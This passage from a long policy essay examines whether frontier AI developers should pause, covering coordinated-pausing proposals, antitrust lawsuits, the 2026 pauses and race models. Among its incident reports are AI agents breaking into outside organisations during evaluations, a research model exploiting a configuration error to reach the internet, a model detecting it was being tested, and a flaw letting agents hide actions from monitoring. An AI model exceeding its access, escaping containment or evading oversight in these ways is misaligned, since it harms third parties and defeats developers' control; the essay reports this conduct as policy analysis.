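The group's estimates are also relevant to a choice that Irving leaves open, whether to stop only the large training runs or smaller research as well. Lifland reports that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks if a company kept to it throughout the takeoff. Pausing every frontier run would cause a longer delay than postponing one, but these figures suggest that a developer that continues its smaller experiments gives up much less progress than "pause" implies. The estimates come from the group's own forecasting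 model, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high for a similar estimate about longer waits.

### Coordinated pausing in 2023

Three years before Irving's post, GovAI published a more formal scheme for stopping together. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to find software vulnerabilities or develop biological weapons.
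2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers contain the model, find out why it failed and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Under this scheme, developers would stop further training, hold back deployment, restrict access to similar models that customers already use, and publish no related research. A developer cannot restrict access to a model once anyone can download it, so Alaga and Schuett would not let participants release frontier models openly.

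If developers use similar methods, a danger in one model is evidence of the same danger in the others, which is a reason to stop even companies whose models have not failed any tests. Stopping everyone also gives each company less reason to avoid looking for dangers, because its rivals would have to stop too.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire a single auditor to test all their models, or be required by law to pause. A law would be the hardest to ignore, while voluntary pausing would need no new institution. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They leave open what counts as sufficiently dangerous and which models count as similar, and both definitions would determine how often the industry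 had to stop.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 included a version of the second step, but no company promised to stop because a rival's model had failed. A scheme triggered by a failed test may also be less reliable now than it seemed in 2023. According to Rodriguez, researchers testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found that around half the time the model could detect that it was being tested.

### Why agreements among rivals are exposed

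Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, applies to agreements. A company that decides on its own to develop more slowly has made no agreement, and its dissatisfied customers can go to a competitor. If all the leading companies agree to slow down, customers have far fewer alternatives. US courts treat an agreement among competitors to limit output much as they treat price fixing.

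The consumers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026 rely on this difference. They object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to the complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they do not object to a company slowing its own progress for safety.

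The plaintiffs filed their complaint on 18 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They allege that most of the coordination happened in public on a single day, 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the heads of the other three companies agreed with him. They also cite the employees' open letter from July as an earlier sign of coordination. The case may depend on whether an essay and three approving replies amount to an agreement.

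So far the court has dealt with who belongs in the case. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused the separation in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not settle whether the companies agreed to anything or broke the law.

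Going first is legally safer than signing a joint promise, but a developer that publicly states terms for its rivals may still take a risk. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had told analysts on a conference call that the company would end a price war with its only rival, but would resume it if the rival did not do the same. The Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled. A developer that said "we have stopped, and will resume in 60 days unless our competitors stop too" would sound similar, even if its purpose was safety. It would probably do better to announce only its own pause and a review date, and to take its demands about rivals to the government. The plaintiffs in the September suit accept that companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for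 regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Felstead points out that the risk of an antitrust case may deter companies from cooperating on safety, even if they would win. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to explain what cooperation the law allows. That same year, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their joint guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. Felstead proposes new guidance, or legislation modelled on existing frameworks for information sharing and joint research. Alaga and Schuett suggest that an independent auditor or industry body could tell other developers about a failed test, which would avoid some of the legal problem.

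Amodei asked for something narrower, a government waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations. That would let companies discuss a pause but might not let them agree to one. A joint pause is also harder to defend than the other cooperation on Felstead's list, such as testing each other's models or sharing accident reports, because it delays products, while the others may make products safer. Legal protection for a joint pause would therefore have to cover pausing explicitly.

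A court or legislature could also impose joint restraint without any agreement among the developers. In November four nonprofit groups asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If the groups won, all five companies would have to stop.

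### Who decides that rivals have followed

A developer that restrains itself first must eventually decide whether its rivals' response is good enough, and the steps companies took in 2026 show how hard that would be. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten its security, which a rival could consider a real pause or a routine repair. Anthropic's delay to its next model is six calendar weeks, but the AI Futures Project estimates the effective delay at two or three days. Each company would have reason to judge its rivals' steps more strictly than its own.

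Statements are no easier to interpret than actions. After someone on social media said he would probably press a "magic button" for a coordinated global slowdown, one of Google DeepMind's policy leads replied with a meme that Shapira took as mockery. Shapira says the reply leaves it unclear whether Hassabis speaks for his company on pausing. One meme is weak evidence of a company's policy, but a rival deciding whether to resume development might not have much better evidence.

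OpenAI made a different conditional promise in its charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. But the charter names no outside judge of whether a rival is safety-conscious or close enough, so OpenAI can always decide that the condition hasn't been met. Irving's first mover would be equally free to decide whether to resume, and a paused company could gain billions of dollars by concluding that nobody has followed.

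The company could reduce this problem if, before pausing, it published a test for whether rivals have followed, though it would need legal advice on the wording. For example, a rival might count as having followed if it starts no training run above a stated amount of computing power within 60 days. Outside evaluators, not the paused company, would check this. The company could still make its own pause stricter and fit it to its own teams, as Irving wants, because only its rivals need a common test.

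Even a good test would not reveal everything. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* considers it reasonable to worry that China might agree to a mutual pause and then secretly train anyway. Amodei responded to this concern in his September essay, arguing that a deal with China must either be verifiable beyond doubt or be so limited that cheating would not threaten a country's survival. A short trial pause easily meets the second condition, which is a good reason to begin with one.

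### Whether a promise to resume removes the pressure

A promise to resume after a temporary pause can add to the pressure on a rival that wants joint restraint, although the rival might instead wait for the pause to end. In the prisoner's dilemma, if A stops for good, B gets 4 a month for racing and has no reason to follow. If A will resume after two months, B gets 4 a month only until then and 1 a month afterward, so it does better by joining.

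Conditional restraint by developer A depends on developer B preferring a joint pause to a joint race. If B thinks the danger is imaginary, or expects to win, the threat that A will return to the race gives B no reason to pause. Changing B's mind would then take evidence, public pressure or law. A temporary pause is also a weaker warning than a permanent stop, because A gives up less.

A rival that is behind can also use the response period to catch up. If B is two months behind A and has 60 days to respond, it can train until the last day and then join the pause level with A. A has to accept this or ask B to stop sooner. Asking B to stop at once would keep A's lead, but B would then have a reason to suspect that the pause was meant to protect that lead.

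If no rival joins the pause, the company still has to decide how much risk it may impose after it resumes. It could return to its fair share of the budget instead of racing at full speed. Rivals would fear this slower return less, so they would have less reason to join the pause. The AI Futures Project accepts that tradeoff when it recommends resuming as slowly as possible. A developer that follows this advice should say so before it pauses, because a threat to race at full speed would be a bluff, and its rivals might well ignore it.

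## Whether rivals follow a developer that holds back

When one developer holds back, displacement is the fraction of the removed risk that its rivals add back. It is negative if they hold back too, zero if they carry on as planned, and positive if they speed up to take the developer's place.

If rivals follow, conditional restraint looks best, because one company's trial pause then lowers the risk from several companies. A developer that waits for its rivals to move first would miss the chance to bring this about. If rivals carry on unchanged, each cut lowers the total risk by the full amount of the cut. That is enough to support fair shares and taking up the slack, but a developer on a trial pause would have to resume. If rivals speed up, staying at the frontier becomes easier to defend. Taking up the slack becomes very hard to sustain, because the developer would be making further cuts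 to offset increases that its earlier cuts had caused. The duty to stop depends least on how rivals respond, at least until displacement passes 1.

When a developer pauses, a rival can pull ahead without speeding up. Rodriguez imagines OpenAI pausing for a month. Today that would put its competitors about a month ahead, but if a competitor's AI could already do all of its research, the gap might grow by several months' worth of work. That would be a serious loss for OpenAI, but displacement is zero if the competitor would have done the same research anyway. Displacement is positive only if the competitor takes risks it would otherwise have avoided, for instance by cutting a safety test short to exploit its lead, or by spending the revenue from OpenAI's former customers on a bigger training run.

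### A game with a shared target

*The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, published in 2008 by Milinski, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues, tested whether people will share a burden to avoid a common loss. Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated part of the experiment, describes the rules. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, it paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, and the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, the players had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing all the money they had left, depending on their group.

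An equal share of the target was €20, half of what each player had. Milinski and colleagues ran ten groups at each level of risk.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Groups that reached €120 | Average amount a player keeps if nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 |

A player who pays an equal share in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep only €4 at a 90 percent risk, and €20 at 50 percent. At 10 percent, players keep more on average by taking the risk, so the failures there are unsurprising. The failures at 90 percent are more troubling, because half the groups missed a target that would have left their members better off. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, players could see everyone's contributions between rounds,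 and most groups still fell just short. A near miss is the worst result, since the players give up almost half their money and may lose the rest anyway.

Later experiments gave the players unequal sums. In *Resource heterogeneity*, players started with €20 to €60, and those with less gave up a larger share of their money. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also found that poor players contributed disproportionately. If developers behaved the same way, the smaller ones would hold back more than the leaders, which is the reverse of what most fair-share rules require.

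Tavoni, Dannenberg, Kallis and colleagues studied who moves first in "Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game" (2011). Every group faced a 50 percent risk of loss if it missed its target. Groups with unequal players did worse than equal groups, but unequal groups did much better when players could announce their planned contributions. In the groups that succeeded, the richer players tended to signal early that they would give more. "Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks" found that messages between players helped cooperative people persevere when the fund fell behind, but genuine free riders ignored them. A developer that went first might therefore do more to keep willing rivals from giving up than to convert unwilling ones.

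There are about as many developers as there were student players, and in both groups each member watches the others closely and would like them to make the sacrifice. But a developer that holds back may lose customers to rivals that don't, which couldn't happen to a student who contributed €4. The students also knew the exact size of the risk, whereas developers disagree widely about theirs.

Success also had an unusually high price. A group had to give up half its money, so paying made sense only if the chance of losing everything was above 50 percent. In general, the break-even risk equals the fraction given up. If restraint reduced every company's value by 5 percent, a 5 percent risk of losing everything would be enough to justify it. So the groups' failures at 10 percent risk do not suggest that AI companies would ignore a 10 percent risk. Narrowly missing the target would also be less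 of a waste for developers, because a total risk of 1.1 percent is much safer than 2.5 percent even if the limit is 1 percent.

The experiment shows that fear of a shared loss is often too weak to produce cooperation, even among people who would all gain from it and can see each other's contributions. We cannot infer from it how large displacement is among AI companies, because that requires evidence of how companies have behaved.

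### The pauses of 2026

Frontier developers held back several times in 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article about Anthropic, recounts an early case. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", so in his view rivals used the time to catch up.

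The later cases mostly followed incidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. The two-week pause covered training aimed at deployment. OpenAI announced it on 18 August and, according to its "Path to Astra" (September 2026), kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

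On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 31 August, the company said in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises) for several weeks.

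In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It did not disclose the resumption until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that wanted to match the length of OpenAI's pause would have had to guess for three weeks whether the pause was over.

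KTVU also lists OpenAI's decision of 28 September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

Anthropic's autumn delay is different, because Amodei says no incident or credible concern of one prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Besides putting off pretraining, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company postponed one frontier model's full internal deployment. Most people learned of the training delay from Amodei's essay of 30 November, but Tech Trenches found it in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, which mentioned a delay of "more than a month". Competitors' lawyers and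 analysts presumably read that prospectus, which would have given rivals about five weeks to respond before the essay appeared.

| Restraint | Rivals' releases soon afterwards | Rivals' own restraint soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (announced 18 August) | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September) | Anthropic discloses its halted evaluations (31 August) |
| Anthropic halts evaluations and some training environments (disclosed 31 August) | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (from 3 September) | Meta says it has delayed a Muse model (15 September) |
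| OpenAI pauses its most capable models' training (late September to 1 October) | Google: Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access (announced 30 September) | None reported |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Google: four Gemini 4 models (mid-October to 18 November). Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | Anthropic discloses its training delay (26 October) |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (disclosed 26 October) and pauses general releases (announced 30 November) | Google: the last of the four Gemini 4 models (18 November) | OpenAI proposes shared limits but announces no delay (30 November) |

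The September dates come from 9to5Mac's "Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model", AFP's "OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra", ETV Bharat's "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns" and 9to5Google's "Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model". The dates of Anthropic's November releases come from Tech Trenches. The count of Google's models comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay and a weak source.

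Anthropic disclosed its halted evaluations less than two weeks after OpenAI announced a pause, and Meta reported a delay two weeks after that. But each company had its own reason to hold back. Claude had hacked three organisations, and KTVU reports that Meta's Muse had broken into another company's systems during a test. The timing in the right-hand column is therefore not enough to show that restraint spreads between developers.

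Public pressure may also have affected several companies at once. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it listed its shares. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

An incident doesn't always lead to a pause, however. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a test in May. According to KTVU, the disclosure followed an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. Google launched its new generation of models within weeks. It also had the example of two pausing rivals, but news coverage shows no comparable pause at Google.

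These cases only partly test the question, because none of the companies presented its restraint as a share of a common limit. OpenAI stopped to repair its defences and resumed once they were repaired. A rival that believed its own defences were sound might have seen no reason to stop too. A company that said "we are cutting our risk to 0.2 percent, which is our fifth of a 1 percent budget" would more clearly be asking the other four to do the same, but no company has tried this.

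The companies agreed much faster in words, with the heads of three rivals endorsing Amodei's September essay within a day. But Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, that they see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma.

OpenAI did not offer to match Anthropic's six-week delay, but it did make a small concession. It decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, has changed over time, which it considers commercially sensitive. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI also published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow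 comparable standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

### Cheaper steps that spread

Companies have been more willing to copy measures that let them keep training. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised similar documents at the AI Seoul Summit that month. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published one, according to GovAI's count.

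Anthropic deserves some credit for other developers' safety frameworks, but governments were also asking for them. The UK government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the Seoul commitments made the request more specific. We can't tell how many frameworks the industry would have without Anthropic's example.

The frameworks also required little of companies until a model crossed a threshold. As models approached the thresholds, companies began to copy each other's exceptions for cases where a rival is careless, too. Even Anthropic did not retain its commitment to pause, which was the demanding part of its policy.

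Amodei thinks rivals copy good practices partly because job candidates praise them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes this effect but cautions that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to name whatever practice Anthropic is proud of, so rivals may get a false impression of what recruits care about. He also argues that rivals copy Anthropic's speed along with its safety practices. If he is right, a list of the good practices that spread leaves out Anthropic's effect on rivals' speed, which adds to the total risk.

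Embedded evaluators are the clearest example of one developer matching another. Before them, outside testing was much narrower. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that since GPT-4 the company has let independent groups test early versions of its models before deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and has a stake in the argument, but the attack did come from agents inside an evaluation.

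Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators on 12 September, the same day Amodei made it. Both companies then had to carry it out.

Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group, and that some evaluators had published an open letter against letting a company's business partners assess it. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the work. A month after the promise, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a more independent choice, a team from the nonprofit METR with employee-like access and the right to publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator.

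A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* doubts that METR's six-person team can audit a frontier developer, since the team would have to read the developer's internal reviews and incident reports while designing its own tests. He calls the arrangement a pilot, which seems fair.

OpenAI took longer and was still finalising its contracts in October, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reposts a CNBC report. OpenAI had also just fired three employees for how they handled sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes that account.

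On 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four good choices but thinks the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly act against their developers. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

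OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An employee's warning might therefore reach the public only as a statement that Apollo could not confirm something.

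OpenAI followed Anthropic, but it took about twice as long and gave evaluators less access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which sets a lower standard than Altman's pledge did. A developer that moves first in the hope of being copied can probably expect rivals to make the same promise at once but carry out a weaker version later, particularly if someone else has offered them an easier standard.

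Outside evaluators can uncover real dangers when a company lets them review its systems. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. But a company can allow such reviews and still train at full speed, so the spread of outside evaluation is poor evidence that rivals would match a cut in training.

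### What can be inferred about displacement

The 2026 cases are good evidence that a short pause by a leading developer does not reliably lead the others to pause. OpenAI paused twice and withheld a model, and Google released four models over the next two months. Rivals may still follow a longer pause, or one that comes with a clear request to join.

The Gemini 4 releases are much weaker evidence that rivals speed up. Companies spend months building a frontier model, so Google must have started work on the Gemini 4 models well before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Google could have brought their release forward by a few weeks, but nobody outside the company knows what it had planned. A rival that did speed up its training in October might not have a model to release until the spring.

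Counting releases also misses the changes that matter most for safety. A developer could add to the total risk without changing its release dates, by shortening its testing by a week or moving chips from safety research to capabilities. But a model released behind strong safeguards may add very little risk.

The effect of a short pause would be hard to detect even with good data. In the earlier example, five developers each impose a risk of 0.5 percent a year. Suppose one of them pauses for six weeks and, on a generous assumption, imposes no risk during that time. This lowers the year's total risk by about 0.06 percentage points. The other four could cancel that reduction over the following year if each raised its risk from 0.5 percent to about 0.514 percent. Nobody can measure a developer's risk anywhere near that precisely.

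We don't know how much restraint Anthropic, the pausing company, exercised. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It accepts that something in the schedule moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but the company is the only source for the dates. Displacement is a fraction, and we know neither its numerator nor its denominator for this delay.

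I think displacement is most likely near zero for pauses of a few weeks, mainly because companies can't change their training plans that quickly. This is a guess based on how long models take to build, and it doesn't extend to longer pauses. If a leading developer paused for a year, its rivals would have time to hire its researchers, win its customers and spend the revenue on chips. Governments would also have time to act, so displacement could be strongly positive or strongly negative.

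Better evidence would start with rivals' plans from before they heard of a pause. Every quarter, each developer could give its embedded evaluators its schedule for training, testing and release, and its split of computing power between capabilities and safety. After another developer pauses, the evaluators could see which dates moved and by how much. They could publish the size of the change without revealing the schedule.

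Regular measurements of progress would also help. If every developer published its perplexity data, as OpenAI has decided to do, outsiders could check whether a developer's progress sped up or slowed down after a competitor paused. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is also useful, but it covers only one company, and researchers would need the same estimate for the others, before and after a pause.

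An incident that leads one company to pause may also alarm its rivals, so if they slow down too, it can be hard to tell whether they are responding to the pause or to the incident. A developer could avoid this problem by committing to a two-week pause during the year and letting an auditor pick the date at random. With only a handful of developers, it might still take years of such pauses to get a clear estimate of the average response.

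Internal documents could settle individual cases sooner. An email explaining why Google moved a launch would be better evidence of how it responded to OpenAI's pauses than a year of release dates. The consumers suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI have to show that the companies changed their plans by agreement, so they will probably request such emails if their case reaches discovery.

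## Whether a cautious developer's lead makes the outcome safer

A careful company that is ahead when AI becomes dangerous could stop for a while, work on safety and still finish first. Plan C depends on this, and so does much of the case for staying at the frontier. Critics doubt that the company would ever stop, and they argue that one more strong competitor makes all the others hurry, which leaves everyone less time for safety work. The same company could both speed up the race and stop to work on safety. For example, its presence might shorten the race by six months, and it might then spend three months on safety at the end.

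### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem that economists still cite. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Here *e* is the "enmity" between teams, and at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

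Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the top team is 0.3 ahead of the second. At an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.3 without being overtaken, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If it took more care, the second team could win by dropping its own precautions and would think the risk worth taking. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. In general, its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

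This supports those who argue for staying in the race, because the leader uses its whole lead for safety, so a longer lead means more safety. But an extra team usually narrows the gap between the first and second teams. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
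|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0 | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is known, the leader is ahead by 0.67 on average with two teams and by 0.33 with five, and the smaller lead makes five teams more dangerous. When no one knows any team's capability, five teams are more dangerous because each is less likely to win, so it expects to lose less by taking a risk that matters only if it wins.

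Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut its precautions. Extra teams also make a disaster more likely, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make a disaster less likely because only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

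The teams in this model all have the same values, so the leader is safer only because its lead allows it to be, not because it cares more about safety. The model therefore describes the pressure on a careful company better than it predicts how that company would respond.

### Why a shared loss may not slow anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a catastrophe may have no effect on when two rivals deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work that people do. The rivals are racing, and the first to deploy AGI takes the whole prize, but both suffer the same loss if the system is unsafe.

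Suppose, with invented figures in billions of dollars, that the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe would cost rivals A and B 2,000 each, and the system is 90 percent likely to be safe. If A deploys first, it can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 − 10, or −120. If it waits and B deploys, A can expect −0.1 × 2,000, or −200. A is therefore 80 better off deploying, even though it expects a loss either way. The expected catastrophe loss is the same in both cases, so A would still be 80 better off deploying first if a catastrophe cost it 20,000.

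Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from about 11 billion dollars, above which going first is better than waiting, to about 233 billion, above which deployment would be worthwhile even for a company with no rival. A larger potential catastrophe raises only the upper end, so the region grows.

Private liability restores the deterrent because only the company that deploys has to pay it. If A owed a further 1,000 when its system proved unsafe, its expected result from going first would fall by 100, to −220. A would then wait, because waiting has an expected result of −200. For A to be as cautious as someone who counted both rivals' losses, the liability would have to be 4,000, twice the loss to one of them.

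Tan would make companies post the penalty in advance, because nobody could collect it after an extinction, and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan acknowledges that no company could post the full penalty, twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still deter some deployments. Sharing the prize would also help, because neither company would gain by being first if the loser were guaranteed half.

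The loss drops out only because Tan assumes that if A waits, B will deploy an equally dangerous system, which is the same as assuming a displacement of 1. If A's waiting instead gave B time to make its system 95 percent safe, A could expect −100 from waiting and would wait even without liability. An improvement from 90 to just over 94 percent would be enough. With a catastrophe cost of 20,000, B would need to reach only a little over 90.4 percent, so a bigger catastrophe would now strengthen the case for waiting. Tan's result is therefore a warning about races in which no developer can influence another's safety.

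The loss also stops cancelling if A believes it is the safer company. If A thinks its own system is 95 percent safe and B's only 85 percent, going first seems to cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 200 to A. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the company most afraid of disaster may be the most eager to deploy. If A is right about B, this eagerness could make the world safer, but Buterin's objection still applies because B may believe the same about A. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a related pressure, the fear that a rival could turn its lead into a decisive advantage, which might drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

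### When a leader can afford to wait

A leading developer may stop out of self-interest if its rival will respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily on its own. The risk of disaster begins when the leader's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and it grows as the gap widens. A disaster would end both companies' profits.

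In the more hopeful outcome, a leader that cares only about its shareholders still uses its lead for safety. It races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Once the rival has caught up, the two companies advance together at the speed of safety research.

Both companies hold back only if the danger is great enough to frighten them both. When the risk is low, they race. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If safety research has fallen too far behind, the leader never stops, because waiting for the research to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued exposure to disaster.

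Pausing also fails against a rival that will race regardless, since the leader gives up its position for only a short period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing such a rival gets 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing from the start. The difference is about 1.5 percent, so a company that gave even a little weight to public safety might well accept the loss.

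Hidden capabilities make this kind of restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a longer lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, more information increases the danger, because teams choose their precautions once and can use information only to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can also use it to catch a rival that has stopped holding back. Real developers can change course, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better for most of the race. Both effects may matter near the end. Tan points out that a leader able to verify that its rival is far behind has time for safety, but a rival that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

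*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the idea that people take more care when they are ahead. In the experiment, pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but raised that player's own chance of a setback. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, those who were ahead tended to choose unsafe development less often, and those who were behind chose it more often.

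This evidence is weak. The experiment was designed to test whether the level of risk and people's attitudes to risk affected their choices, and found no significant effect of either. The result about being ahead came from a later, exploratory analysis and was statistically significant only in some versions of it. Each player also risked only a private setback, not a shared catastrophe. A clearer result was that people were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. If developers behave the same way, a careful leader that visibly chooses safety might make its rivals more likely to choose it too, even though being behind pushes them towards unsafe development.

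Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can cause premature deployment, but that firms may also delay to learn from a rival's experience. Followers can benefit from waiting only if everyone survives the leader's first serious mistake.

### Staying or leaving

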